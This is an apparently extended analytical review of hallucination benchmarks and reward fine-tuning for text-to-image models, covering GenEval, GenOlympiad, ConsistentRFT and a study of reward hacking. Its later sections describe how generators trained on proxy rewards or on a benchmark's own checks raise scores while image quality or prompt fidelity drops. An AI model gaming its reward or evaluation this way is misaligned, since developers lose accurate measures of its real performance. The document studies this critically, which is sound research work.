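All four methods measure recall, which corresponds to Kasaei and Rohban's lower bound. Measuring additions would also require precision, the share of what is in the picture that the user asked for. The user asked for two apples and a cup, and the picture contains all three objects, so recall is 3/3 if colour is ignored. But the picture also contains a third apple and an orange, so precision is only 3/5.

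The hard part is deciding what counts as an addition. Apples and cups usually sit on something, so the picture probably contains a table. Counting the table as an addition would lower precision to 3/6, although few users would object to its being there. A useful measure would therefore need a rule for what a prompt reasonably implies. The rule could come from people marking the objects that surprise them, or from a language model predicting which objects belong in the scene.

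A measure of additions would also need an accurate list of everything in the picture, which is hard to make. Ghosh and colleagues found that when a picture contained several objects of the same kind, their detector reported too many, so they raised its confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 for counting prompts. Each false detection would look like an unrequested object, but a stricter detector would miss real ones.

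Some additions are a problem only when they keep happening, as in Kasaei and Rohban's example of the white wedding cake. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* measures one kind of repeated addition, unrequested visual styles, by having a judge answer the same four yes-or-no questions about every image, whatever the prompt. Researchers can then compare how often a style appears before and after training, but only for the styles the questions cover.

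### Facts that the prompt doesn't state

A user who asks for "a molecule of methane" might get an image of a molecule with five hydrogen atoms instead of four. The image would still pass a question based only on the prompt, such as "Is there a molecule?" Lim and colleagues designed I-HallA, a test presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, to find such errors.

They collected 200 prompts based on three science and two history textbooks. Each prompt came with a factual image, usually the one in the book, and one image from each of five generators, for a total of 1,200 prompt-image pairs. GPT-4o explained what was right or wrong in the images and used the explanations to write five multiple-choice questions per prompt. Ten people reviewed the 1,000 questions, and GPT-4o then answered them for each image.

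| Images | Science, share of answers correct | History, share of answers correct | Science, all five correct | History, all five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Factual images | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Even for the factual images in the last row, all five answers were right only about half the time, so many failures must come from the questions or the judge. Each question has five options, so guessing would give a score of about 0.2. Stable Diffusion v1.5's science score of 0.31 is not far above that.

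The reviewers made ten images per prompt with each generator and kept the one with the most obvious factual error, so the scores reflect each model's worst images more than its average ones.

Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-4o's scores and those of 53 people, but it is based on only ten images, four of which were factual. Raters can agree much more easily when comparing a textbook illustration with a badly wrong picture than when comparing two pictures with minor errors.

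A judge may also answer from memory instead of from the image. When asked how many hydrogen atoms a picture of methane shows, it may report four without counting them, because methane has four. Zhao and colleagues found that judges tend to report what a picture should show, so this is a real concern for I-HallA.

### Counting without a prompt

A wrong number of objects is an easier factual error to define. Fu and colleagues used three collections of fixed-count training images. The first had 30,000 pictures of simple shapes, the second had 30,000 realistic computer-generated pictures of a table with at most one mug, one apple and one clock, and the third had 5,050 photographs of hands. For the first two, a generated picture was also wrong if it contained no objects.

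This design avoids the main difficulty in measuring additions, which is deciding what a prompt implies. A second mug is an error because no training picture has two. But the method covers only the objects it was designed to count, so it would miss a banana on the table.

The researchers trained a diffusion model on each collection and automatically counted the objects in the pictures each model generated. They also varied the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures with each kind of error.

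| Sampler and number of steps | Wrong number of shapes | Wrong number of table objects | Wrong number of fingers | Hand too deformed or unclear to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPM-Solver-1, 25 steps | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| DPM-Solver-1, 100 steps | 2.3 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 10.6 |
| DPM-Solver-2, 100 steps | 2.2 | 7.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| DDPM, 1,000 steps | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 |

DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, made the fewest errors of every kind. Increasing DPM-Solver-1 from 25 to 100 steps produced fewer deformed hands but more hands with the wrong number of fingers. Fu and colleagues conclude that extra steps can worsen counting hallucinations.

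Much of this increase probably occurred because fewer hands were too deformed for their fingers to be counted, so more hands could be classed as having the wrong number. Among hands with countable fingers, the share with the wrong number rose only from 15.8% to 16.3%. The extra steps seem to have made hands clearer without making the number of fingers more accurate.

The researchers found similar trends in 5,050 pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated from ten prompts about hands, so the pattern isn't limited to small models trained for the experiment.

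They also trained a model to generate an outline of the hand together with the picture. In one comparison, this reduced wrong finger counts from 16.0% to 9.7%. But FID worsened from 23.4 to 32.1, so a developer choosing between the two models by FID would have picked the one that got the finger count wrong more often.

### How GenEval stopped being informative

GenEval gradually stopped being a useful benchmark because good models could no longer improve on it and its scores no longer matched what people see.

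Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgements of images that eight generators made from GenEval's prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, scored 44.8% on GenEval and 42.5% with human judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% on GenEval and 93.1% with human judges. The researchers call this growing gap benchmark drift.

A detector trained on COCO can misidentify objects in images from newer models. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When a newer model drew a table differently, the detector found a bench and no dining table. The rule for checking positions can also fail correct images, such as one of a suitcase under a table, because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

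*EPIC* (2026) describes a method for improving how well images match prompts. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the method's images that GenEval had failed, and judged that 190 of them met the requirements. This suggests that most of the remaining failures were the detector's mistakes, although it relies on one AI model checking another. The check also covered only failed images, so it could not find any that GenEval had wrongly passed.

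Image models had nearly solved the benchmark by late 2025, when judged by people. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7% of the images right when a language model first added detail to the prompts.

Reward fine-tuning created another problem, because a model can be trained on the same checks that are used to score it. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%. They made the training prompts with GenEval's own scripts, leaving out the test prompts, and used its checks to calculate the reward. They also used more training prompts for the categories where the model was weak. Its score rose from 24% to 99% for positions and from 50% to 95% for counting.

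A large part of this improvement is probably real, since the original model often put objects in the wrong place. But 95% is suspiciously high for this detector. It scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at only 82.1% with expanded prompts, even though people judged 96.7% of those images correct. To reach 95%, a model has to draw images that are correct and easy for the detector to recognize. Flow-GRPO may have trained the model to separate objects clearly, or to draw them from angles common in COCO. This would be harmless for most users, but it would make the improvement look larger than it is. People would have to judge the new images to find out how much of the gain is real.

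A further experiment shows that a model can keep a high GenEval score while its image quality drops sharply. Liu and colleagues normally penalised the model for moving too far from its original version. With the penalty, the model scored 95% on GenEval, and an automatic measure of image quality fell only slightly, from 4.07 to 4.01. Without the penalty, it also scored 95%, but image quality fell to 2.77.

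### Newer tests and scores in 2026

Several newer benchmarks use harder prompts. According to *DraCo* (2025), GenEval++ combines more requirements and scores them more strictly. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) uses multimodal judges to look for particular failures, such as the wrong number of objects or the wrong colour.

GenEval 2 is the most direct replacement for GenEval. Its 800 prompts each contain between three and ten elements, such as an object, a number, a colour or a relation. One asks for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". People judged that the best model, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of individual elements right, but got every element right in only 35.8% of images.

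Arithmetic explains much of that gap. If each element had an 85.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, 62% of images with three elements would be completely correct, but only 20% of those with ten. The average over the whole benchmark would be about 38%, close to the actual result. An all-or-nothing score therefore depends almost as much on the length of the prompts as on the model, and can't be compared between benchmarks.

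GenOlympiad, published in October 2026, is harder still. Its 801 prompts include requests for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun and for 23 dice that add up to 131. An image scores zero if it fails any easy question, such as whether it contains many dice. If it passes them all, the strict score also requires it to pass every hard question, while the relaxed score gives partial credit.

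| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with computer code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Hu and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that current models find difficult, so these low scores don't mean that the best image models usually ignore their prompts. Many of the prompts require calculation or specialist knowledge as well as drawing. Having another model rewrite the prompts more than doubled the strict score of GPT-Image-2.5, which suggests that it could often draw the right picture once the prompt described what should be in it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest because it could reason about the problem and write a program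 to draw the answer, but its pictures were less attractive than those of GPT-Image-2.5.

The benchmark also addresses judges' weakness at counting. To count dice, for example, the program has a judge help draw a box around each one and check the boxes, then counts them with ordinary code. On 117 questions that needed such help, the judge's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it was asked directly and 91.5% with the boxes or other guide lines.

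When the program can't place these marks reliably, it leaves the task out of the model's score. This happened more often with weaker models. The program may fail because an object is small or partly hidden, or because it is too badly drawn to recognise. If many of the excluded images were badly drawn, the weaker models' scores are too high.

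## One study that reports both levels: ConsistentRFT

ConsistentRFT is a variant of reward fine-tuning that aims to reduce hallucinations at both levels. Tan and colleagues, of Tencent and two Chinese universities, report that it cut low-level hallucinations by 49% and high-level ones by 38% compared with DanceGRPO, an existing method that also adapts GRPO to image generators. Both percentages follow from their measurements, but the 38% mostly reflects things other than missing objects or wrong colours.

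The later version of the paper, *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL*, renames the method DGPO. The project page shows the new title above the old abstract, which uses the old name. The older name is less confusing because Liu and colleagues use DGPO in their survey for a different method, Direct Group Preference Optimization.

Tan and colleagues wanted to explain why these errors become more common during reward fine-tuning. One of their examples is a prompt for a manga-style picture of a sci-fi machine shop in a shipping container. Existing methods filled the picture with irrelevant details, and the researchers point out that the prompt doesn't mention humans. According to mode interpolation and similar theories, hallucinations come from the way a network smooths its training images. But reward fine-tuning uses no real images, so something else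 must cause the increase. The researchers propose two causes, one in how the model generates its training images and one in how it learns from them.

### Why shared initial noise mostly teaches detail

DanceGRPO gives every image in a group the same initial noise, so the images differ only because of the noise added during the sampling steps. For the prompt "a boy and a dog on a beach", a group might contain twelve pictures of the same boy in the same place, all without a dog. They would differ mainly in small details, such as the texture of the sand.

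A simplified example with two images shows why this matters. Suppose the better image has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. Let *g + a* be the change to the network that would make the better image more likely, and *g + b* the change that would do the same for the worse one. Here *g* covers everything the two images have in common, including the boy's position and the missing dog, while *a* and *b* cover their details. The total update is

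$$(+1)(g+a) + (-1)(g+b) = (g+a)-(g+b) = a-b$$

The common part cancels, so the model learns to prefer one texture of sand over the other but learns nothing about whether to draw a dog. The same happens in a group of twelve, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. In practice, the common parts are only roughly equal, so they don't cancel completely.

If each image starts from its own initial noise, one may contain a dog that the others don't. The layouts then differ, and the update includes that difference.

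Comparing details is also risky because reward models may judge them unreliably. Tan and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on simple choices between images tends to give scores that change unevenly when an image changes slightly. Training on such small differences can lead to images that score well but look bad. Group normalisation probably makes this worse, because it turns even tiny score differences into full-sized advantages.

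To test the roles of initial noise and step noise, ConsistentRFT generated groups of 12 images for each of 50 prompts and repeated this 50 times. In some groups, the images shared their initial noise and differed only in step noise. In others, both varied. The groups with independent initial noise were much more diverse in CLIP features, and their scores from the reward model ImageReward varied more.

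This shows that initial noise adds a lot of variety, which the argument depends on. It is weaker evidence that step noise affects only details, because the experiment had no groups in which only the initial noise varied, and CLIP's features mostly reflect a picture's content, so they may miss changes in texture. Stronger step noise would probably change the layout as well.

Shared initial noise also can't explain every method's faults. Flow-GRPO gives each image in a group its own initial noise, and Tan and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem in its images, which were blurred and had too little detail.

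### Why noisy paths may bend the model's straight ones

Pretraining teaches a flow model to follow nearly straight paths from noise to picture. Tan and colleagues argue that reward fine-tuning distorts these paths because it makes the model imitate noisy ones.

Their derivation starts with a single generation step. (Their paper counts time down from 1 for noise to 0 for the finished picture.) The model predicts the next state of the array, *μ_θ*, and the training program adds step noise to get the actual next state, *x_{t−1}*. The noise follows a normal distribution, so the log-probability of the step is

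$$\log p_\theta = -\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c) - x_{t-1}\rVert^2}{2\eta^2\Delta t} + \text{constant}$$

Here *η* is the strength of the step noise and *Δt* is the length of the step. GRPO raises or lowers this probability according to the image's advantage *A*, which gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[-\omega(t)\,A\,\nabla_\theta \lVert \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c) - x_{t-1}\rVert^2\right]$$

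where *ω(t)* is a positive weight. If the probability of a step has already moved past a set limit in the desired direction, GRPO ignores that step and the gradient is zero.

Suppose the model predicts 0.50 for a pixel and the step noise moves it to 0.54. Training then pulls the prediction toward 0.54 if the finished image gets a positive advantage, and pushes it away if the advantage is negative. Tan and colleagues call this trajectory imitation.

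ConsistentRFT derives similar formulas for two other methods. DDPO, an older method, weights by the reward instead of the advantage. DPO, which learns from pairs of images, pulls the model toward the path of the preferred image and away from the path of the other. The pull is strongest when the model doesn't yet favour the preferred image.

The formulas are useful, but they don't prove that imitation causes damage. Step noise is as likely to raise a pixel's value as to lower it, so its pulls on the model should average out over many images unless the noise affects the reward. This kind of training is supposed to learn from the noise that does. The more convincing part of the argument is that nothing in the reward objective keeps the paths straight.

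Tan and colleagues measured how much generation paths bend by calculating the average squared distance between each path and a straight line from its initial noise to its finished image. This was 0.30 for the untuned model, 0.32 after DDPO and 0.35 after MixGRPO, which adds step noise only within a moving window of steps. Adding ConsistentRFT lowered the DDPO value to 0.30 and the MixGRPO value to 0.31. The increases after tuning were small compared with the increase in visible defects. After DDPO, for example, the distance rose by about 7%, but Laplacian variance, which measures sharpness, roughly quadrupled.

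Straighter paths should also allow a model to generate good images in fewer steps. With ConsistentRFT, reducing the number of steps to 20 cut the time per image from 36 to 14 seconds and barely changed the average of seven quality scores (from 2.212 to 2.215). DanceGRPO's example images got worse with fewer steps.

### The two remedies

The remedy for shared initial noise is to alternate. In each period of 40 training iterations, the first 30 use groups with shared initial noise and the last 10 use groups with independent initial noise. The model therefore sometimes compares details and sometimes compares whole scenes. (The pseudocode in the paper has the two kinds of group the wrong way round, but the equation and the text agree.)

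An optional extension reduces the computation needed for training. The model starts 12 images, and after 12 of the 16 generation steps it quickly predicts what each will look like. A clustering program uses these predictions to choose six varied images, and the model finishes only those. Training then treats the six finished images and the six unfinished ones as separate groups.

The remedy for bent paths is a consistency penalty. At any point, a flow model can guess the finished picture in one jump by assuming that its current velocity will stay the same:

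$$\hat{x}_\theta(x_t,t) = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

On a perfectly straight path, this guess is the same at every step. The penalty is the squared difference between the current model's guess at one step and an earlier version's guess at the next step:

$$\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(x_t,t) - \hat{x}_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1},t-1)\rVert^2$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50 at time 0.5, and its velocity is −0.6. The model's prediction for time 0 is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. On a straight path, the pixel reaches 0.56 at time 0.4, and the prediction is again 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.80. The two predictions match, so there is no penalty. If the velocity at time 0.4 is −0.7 instead, the second prediction becomes 0.84 and the penalty is 0.04², or 0.0016.

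The penalty applies only at time 0.6 or below, because guesses from noisier states are unreliable. A penalty weight of one millionth worked well, but a weight ten times larger could cause saturation, which is itself a visible defect.

Tan and colleagues also offer a proof that if the penalty is zero, the new model's predictions stay very close to the old model's as the steps get shorter. The proof assumes that the old model's predictions at neighbouring steps differ only by a tiny numerical error. That is true for straight paths without noise, but the difference is larger on curved paths, and step noise adds to it. Even if the proof were sound, it would show only that the new model resembles the old one, not that it hallucinates less.

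### The main results

The main experiments used FLUX.1 dev, a flow model, with prompts from the HPDv2 collection. The reward came from HPS-v2.1, a model that predicts human preferences. Each group had 12 images, and each image took 16 steps to generate during training. The researchers measured low-level hallucinations with the four pixel statistics and high-level ones with the judge's score, which runs from 0 (no problem) to 5 (worst).

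The last column of the table is calculated from the others. It shows how much of the increase caused by DanceGRPO disappeared with ConsistentRFT.

| Measure | Untuned model | DanceGRPO | With ConsistentRFT | Fall from DanceGRPO | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian variance | 977 | 5,348 | 1,421 | 73.4% | 90% |
| High-frequency energy | 26 | 91 | 45 | 50.5% | 71% |
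| Spread near edges | 61 | 68 | 57 | 16.2% | More than all |
| Noise | 0.27 | 2.10 | 0.93 | 55.7% | 64% |
| Judge's score | 0.66 | 2.04 | 1.26 | 38.2% | 57% |

The 49% is the plain average of the falls in the four pixel statistics:

$$\frac{73.4 + 50.5 + 16.2 + 55.7}{4} = 49.0$$

The 38% is the fall in the judge's score. Both figures compare ConsistentRFT with DanceGRPO, not with the model before fine-tuning. Compared with that model, ConsistentRFT's judge score was still almost twice as high, and its noise statistic was more than three times as high. The method therefore reduces the defects that reward fine-tuning adds but does not eliminate them.

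The 49% average depends on some arbitrary choices. Laplacian variance squares the differences in brightness, so halving all of them lowers it by 75% but lowers high-frequency energy by only 50%. Using the square root of Laplacian variance would change the measured fall from 73% to 48% and reduce the average to 43%. The average also counts sharpness more than once, because several of the statistics respond to it.

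Some of the fall could also come from blur, which lowers all three statistics that respond to edges. The spread near edges was lower than the untuned model's, which could mean softer edges or just less contrast. But the other three statistics stayed above the untuned model's, so the images probably didn't become blurred overall.

The percentages also differ between methods. When Tan and colleagues added ConsistentRFT to DDPO, the four statistics fell by about 36% on average, and the judge's score fell by 63%. With MixGRPO, the falls were 47% and 24%. The reductions of 49% and 38%, which the abstract calls "average reductions", are therefore results for one combination of methods, not an average over all of them.

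ConsistentRFT made this improvement while keeping almost 90% of DanceGRPO's reward gain. The HPS score rose from 0.312 to 0.353 with DanceGRPO and to 0.348 with ConsistentRFT.

### Comparison with other ways to limit the damage

Tan and colleagues also compared their method with four existing ways to limit reward hacking:

- LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.
- A KL penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original version.
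- Early stopping ends the training before the model gets worse.
- PrefGRPO bases the reward on comparisons between pairs of images in a group.

| Method | Judge's score | Noise | ImageReward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.66 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| DanceGRPO | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| With LoRA | 1.93 | 2.00 | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| With a KL penalty | 1.65 | 2.22 | 1.11 | 0.37 |
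| With early stopping | 2.39 | 2.29 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| PrefGRPO | 1.84 | 2.24 | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| With ConsistentRFT | 1.26 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.38 |

ConsistentRFT did best of the fine-tuned models on every measure. The KL penalty lowered the judge's score by 19%, the second-best result, but its noise statistic was slightly worse than DanceGRPO's.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the alternatives. The researchers chose the settings for their own method by testing them on 400 held-out prompts, but they report only one strength for the KL penalty. A stronger penalty might have reduced the judge's score further, though probably with a smaller gain in reward.

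Early stopping had an even greater disadvantage, because training stopped only when the HPS score on the held-out prompts began to fall. In reward hacking, the score often keeps rising while the images get worse, so this rule would tend to stop training too late. Stopping when a different score fell, such as CLIP's, would have been a better test of early stopping.

It is also odd that early stopping made the judge's score 17% worse than ordinary DanceGRPO training. Perhaps the run lasted longer, or the score varies considerably between runs. The results tables give no range for repeated training runs, so it's hard to know how large a difference has to be to rule out chance. The gap between 2.04 and 1.26 is probably large enough, but the gap between 2.04 and 1.93 may not be.

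### What the high-level score measures

The high-level score is the average of the three rows in the table. The value for grid patterns after DanceGRPO is calculated from the other two scores and the average.

| Fault | Untuned model | DanceGRPO | With ConsistentRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural sharpening | 1.00 | 2.76 | 1.81 |
| Irrelevant details | 0.87 | 2.69 | 1.59 |
| Grid patterns | 0.12 | About 0.67 | 0.37 |

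Viewers can see sharpening and grid patterns without reading the prompt, and the pixel statistics are also meant to detect these defects. Only the item on irrelevant details has much to do with meaning. The instructions describe these details as "extra details unrelated to prompt, over-decoration, information overload". This item could include an unrequested person in the machine shop, which Kasaei and Rohban would also count as a hallucination, but it also covers ordinary clutter.

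No item covers a missing object or a wrong attribute. If the prompt asked for a raccoon riding a fox and the picture showed only the raccoon, with natural sharpness and a plain forest background, a judge that followed the instructions could give it a perfect score of 0. The prompt is optional in the judge's instructions, so that researchers can use them for tasks that have no prompt.

One sample image, of someone in a uniform covered with medals in front of an ornate background, scored 3.2 for sharpening, 3.5 for irrelevant details and 0 for grids, an average of 2.23. Another sample, an anime picture of a pilot with a few decorations on the jacket, averaged 0.83. The average DanceGRPO image was therefore rated nearly as overdone as the first sample, and the average ConsistentRFT image fell between the two.

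In this study, "high-level" describes the measuring tool more than the error. The pixel formulas produce the low-level scores and the multimodal judge produces the high-level score, but both respond to harsh edges and grids, so the two percentages partly measure the same improvement.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues give missing objects and incorrect attributes as examples of the errors that fell by 38%, but the high-level score covers neither. Their examples of low-level hallucinations include deformations, which the four pixel statistics can't identify. The ConsistentRFT paper's change of title doesn't explain the discrepancy, because both versions use the same three items for the high-level score.

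The survey also describes the method inaccurately. Liu and colleagues say that ConsistentRFT alternates between resolutions or granularities within a single training iteration, but it alternates between sources of noise from one iteration to the next. They also say that the consistency penalty aligns the updates from different steps, but it compares predictions of the finished picture. Readers who know the study only from the survey could easily conclude that ConsistentRFT cut missing objects by more than a third.

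### What happened to prompt alignment

Tan and colleagues treat mismatches with the prompt as a separate problem with its own scores. One of these, the CLIP score, fell from 0.388 for the untuned model to 0.361 after DanceGRPO. It recovered to 0.384 with ConsistentRFT, which reversed about 85% of the fall.

The semantic score from another model, Unified Reward, was more favourable to ConsistentRFT. The untuned model scored 3.365, which fell to 3.300 with DanceGRPO and rose to 3.408 with ConsistentRFT. Together, the two scores suggest that ConsistentRFT prevented most of the loss of alignment and may have improved on the untuned model.

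Neither score counts particular errors, though. CLIP often fails to match colours to the right objects, and a small drop in the average CLIP score could come from a few missing objects or from a slight change in the style of every image.

GenEval is a more direct test because it checks for such errors. With alternating initial noise added to Flow-GRPO, the overall score rose from 0.95 to 0.96. Counting rose from 0.95 to 0.97, and matching colours to the right objects from 0.86 to 0.89, while positions fell from 0.99 to 0.98. Colour-matching failures therefore fell from 14% to 11%, or by about a fifth. This drop is the study's closest measurement of the errors that the survey lists, and it is much smaller than the 38% fall. The starting scores were already high, and training on GenEval's own checks may make both versions look better than they are.

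The abstract also reports an improvement of 5.1% on "out-of-domain metrics", meaning scores other than the training reward. But this is the improvement in an average of seven scores that includes the training reward, HPS. Without HPS, the improvement is still 4.9%. The larger problem is that the scores have very different scales. The aesthetic score is around 6, and its increase accounts for about half of the improvement. The CLIP score is around 0.4, so even if it fell to zero, the average would drop by less than 3%. The average is therefore almost useless for judging whether images match their prompts.

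Changing the reward also prevented the fall in CLIP. When Tan and colleagues trained DanceGRPO with both CLIP and HPS as rewards, the CLIP score rose to 0.407 without alternating initial noise or a consistency penalty. This suggests that alignment fell in the main experiment partly because HPS didn't reward it enough. But Unified Reward's semantic score fell slightly, from 3.365 to 3.333, so some of the increase in CLIP may have been reward hacking. Adding ConsistentRFT raised the semantic score to 3.493, while CLIP stayed high at 0.401. The choice of reward and the training method both seem to matter.

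### How independent the evaluation was

The evaluation was partly independent of the training. Neither the pixel statistics nor the judge's score was part of the reward, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them directly. The pixel statistics are simple formulas, and the judge is a general Qwen model that Tan and colleagues did not train. ImageReward and Unified Reward also rated ConsistentRFT's images higher than DanceGRPO's.

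But the researchers who developed the method also decided which faults the judge should look for, wrote its instructions and chose the three reference pictures that show it what too much or moderate detail looks like. All three pictures are for the prompt about a raccoon riding a fox, which the paper also uses to illustrate the failures of earlier methods. If the bad example came from DanceGRPO, the judge may have penalised that method's particular style. The paper doesn't report how closely the judge's scores match human ratings of the same three faults.

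Tan and colleagues cite a user study in support of their results, but it doesn't answer this criticism because it measured which images people preferred. People might prefer an image for its colours or composition as well as for having fewer defects. The paper's text also doesn't give the number of participants or the question they answered. A better study would ask people to mark halos, grids, deformed hands and missing objects separately, without telling them which method had produced each image.

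### Whether the two levels have different causes

Tan and colleagues argue that groups with shared initial noise make the model overemphasise details and neglect the overall meaning, so the same cause contributes to both low-level and high-level hallucinations. They don't quite claim that step noise causes low-level errors and initial noise controls high-level ones, though the study could be read that way. They also say that trajectory imitation makes results inconsistent and existing hallucinations worse.

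They tested the parts of their method by adding them one at a time to DanceGRPO:

| Training method | HPS score (the reward) | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.312 | 0.388 | 1.09 |
| Shared initial noise only | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.16 |
| Independent initial noise only | 0.326 | 0.375 | 1.14 |
| Alternating | 0.349 | 0.376 | 1.19 |
| Alternating, with the consistency penalty | 0.348 | 0.384 | 1.30 |
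| The same, with clustering | 0.348 | 0.373 | 1.28 |

CLIP fell to 0.375 with independent initial noise and to 0.361 with shared initial noise, but the reward also rose much less with independent noise. For each 0.01 gained in HPS, CLIP fell by about 0.009 with independent noise and about 0.007 with shared noise. The smaller loss of alignment with independent noise may therefore just mean that the model had changed less.

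Alternating is more convincing because it achieved about 90% of DanceGRPO's gain in reward with less than half the loss in CLIP. In the full method, raising the proportion of groups with independent initial noise from a quarter to three quarters also had roughly the expected effect, increasing CLIP from 0.384 to 0.389 and lowering HPS from 0.348 to 0.342.

The consistency penalty also improved alignment, raising the CLIP score from 0.376 to 0.384, so it does more than remedy low-level defects. Clustering shortened training by almost a fifth but reduced the CLIP score to 0.373. The main results match the scores of the version without clustering, so a developer who used the faster version should expect worse alignment than those results suggest.

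Other results don't fit a simple division by type of noise. With DDPO, CLIP scores were nearly the same for shared initial noise (0.391) and independent initial noise (0.389). In the GenEval test, Flow-GRPO already used independent initial noise, so the alternation added groups with shared initial noise. If training on these groups improved only low-level details, it shouldn't have made the model better at counting or matching colours to objects.

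In the example images, training only with shared initial noise led to over-sharpening and a build-up of detail, while training only with independent initial noise led to blur. But blur and over-sharpening are both low-level defects, so this difference doesn't distinguish low-level from high-level hallucinations.

Comparing the existing methods gives better evidence that the levels can vary independently. DDPO and MixGRPO raised Laplacian variance almost equally, from 977 to 3,895 and 3,900, and both greatly increased the judge's score. But the CLIP score rose slightly to 0.391 with DDPO and fell to 0.346 with MixGRPO. A fine-tuned model's images can therefore become much harsher without matching their prompts less well, at least as measured by CLIP.

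This still doesn't show what causes each kind of error. DDPO and MixGRPO differ in several ways, and MixGRPO also raised the reward far more. ConsistentRFT tests its parts separately but doesn't report the pixel statistics or the judge's score for those tests, so we can't tell which remedy reduced the defects. To find out, researchers would have to train models with each remedy alone, stop training at the same reward, and count the visible defects and the missing or wrong objects in the images.

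## Whether reward hacking is a kind of hallucination

ConsistentRFT reduced visible defects while keeping most of the gain in reward, and Tan and colleagues compared it with standard remedies for reward hacking. This might suggest that hallucination and reward hacking are the same problem. Liu and colleagues come close to saying so in their survey, where they write that ConsistentRFT "treats reward hacking as a form of visual hallucination".

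The first version of the ConsistentRFT paper says that reward hacking is "closely related to visual hallucination and is likely one of the ...". The later version says only that the two are "closely related". Neither version claims that reward hacking is a kind of hallucination, which is different from saying that it causes hallucination.

The survey misreports the paper, but its claim could still be right. The claim also matters in practice, because developers will try to repair whichever they blame, the generator or the score.

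### A rising score and a falling goal

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define reward hacking as what happens when training on an imperfect proxy score makes a model worse at the true objective. Let *P* be a model's average proxy score and *G* its average success at the real goal. If *θ* is the model before fine-tuning and *θ′* the model afterwards, reward hacking has occurred when

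$$P(\theta') > P(\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad G(\theta') < G(\theta)$$

Suppose a developer wants pictures that customers will use. If fine-tuning raises the reward model's average score but lowers the share of usable pictures from 60% to 50%, that is reward hacking. If the share rises to 62% instead, it is not reward hacking, even if many of the pictures still have six-fingered hands. Some researchers use the term more loosely and include cases where the score rises but the intended outcome does not improve.

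*G* is difficult to measure because nobody has a formula for what users want. Researchers usually substitute scores that were not part of the reward. A fall in one of these scores is a warning sign, but the score may be wrong or measure something the user doesn't care about.

### One model and several rewards

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used three rewards separately:

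- HPS predicts which images people will prefer.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, checks for the objects in the prompt.
- ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal model, judges whether the image matches the prompt.

They also trained a model on HPS and Grounding DINO together. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, but they plot only the first 1,200 steps of the smaller model's HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon after.

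Each reward mainly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for having the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did roughly the reverse. No reward consistently raised the three broader scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward. The combined reward gave steadier but smaller improvements.

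The rewards also affected how the images looked. HPS led to striking colours and vivid backgrounds, often so saturated that they looked unreal, and adding Grounding DINO didn't fix this. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism, presumably because objects are easier to detect against a plain background.

Under all the rewards, Hong and colleagues found structural artifacts such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They call this a universal failure and a deeper form of reward hacking.

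The evidence is weaker than that description implies. The paper shows example images but doesn't report how many defects the model produced before and after training. Its own automatic artifact score didn't improve meaningfully under any of the existing rewards, which suggests that training failed to remove artifacts, not that it added them.

But in their tests on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o judges the images, every reward improved all three of the smaller model's scores. HPS training raised consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296, realism from 0.355 to 0.452 and aesthetics from 0.379 to 0.612. If WISE is a fair measure of the goal, this model got better and the strict definition of reward hacking doesn't apply.

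The larger model is a better example. HPS training lowered its consistency from 0.434 to 0.416 and its realism from 0.547 to 0.475, but raised its aesthetics from 0.553 to 0.653. WISE weights consistency at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%, so the overall score fell from 0.469 to 0.451. With equal weights, it would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515. The images are therefore evidence of reward hacking for a developer who mostly wants accurate pictures, but not for one who values all three qualities equally.

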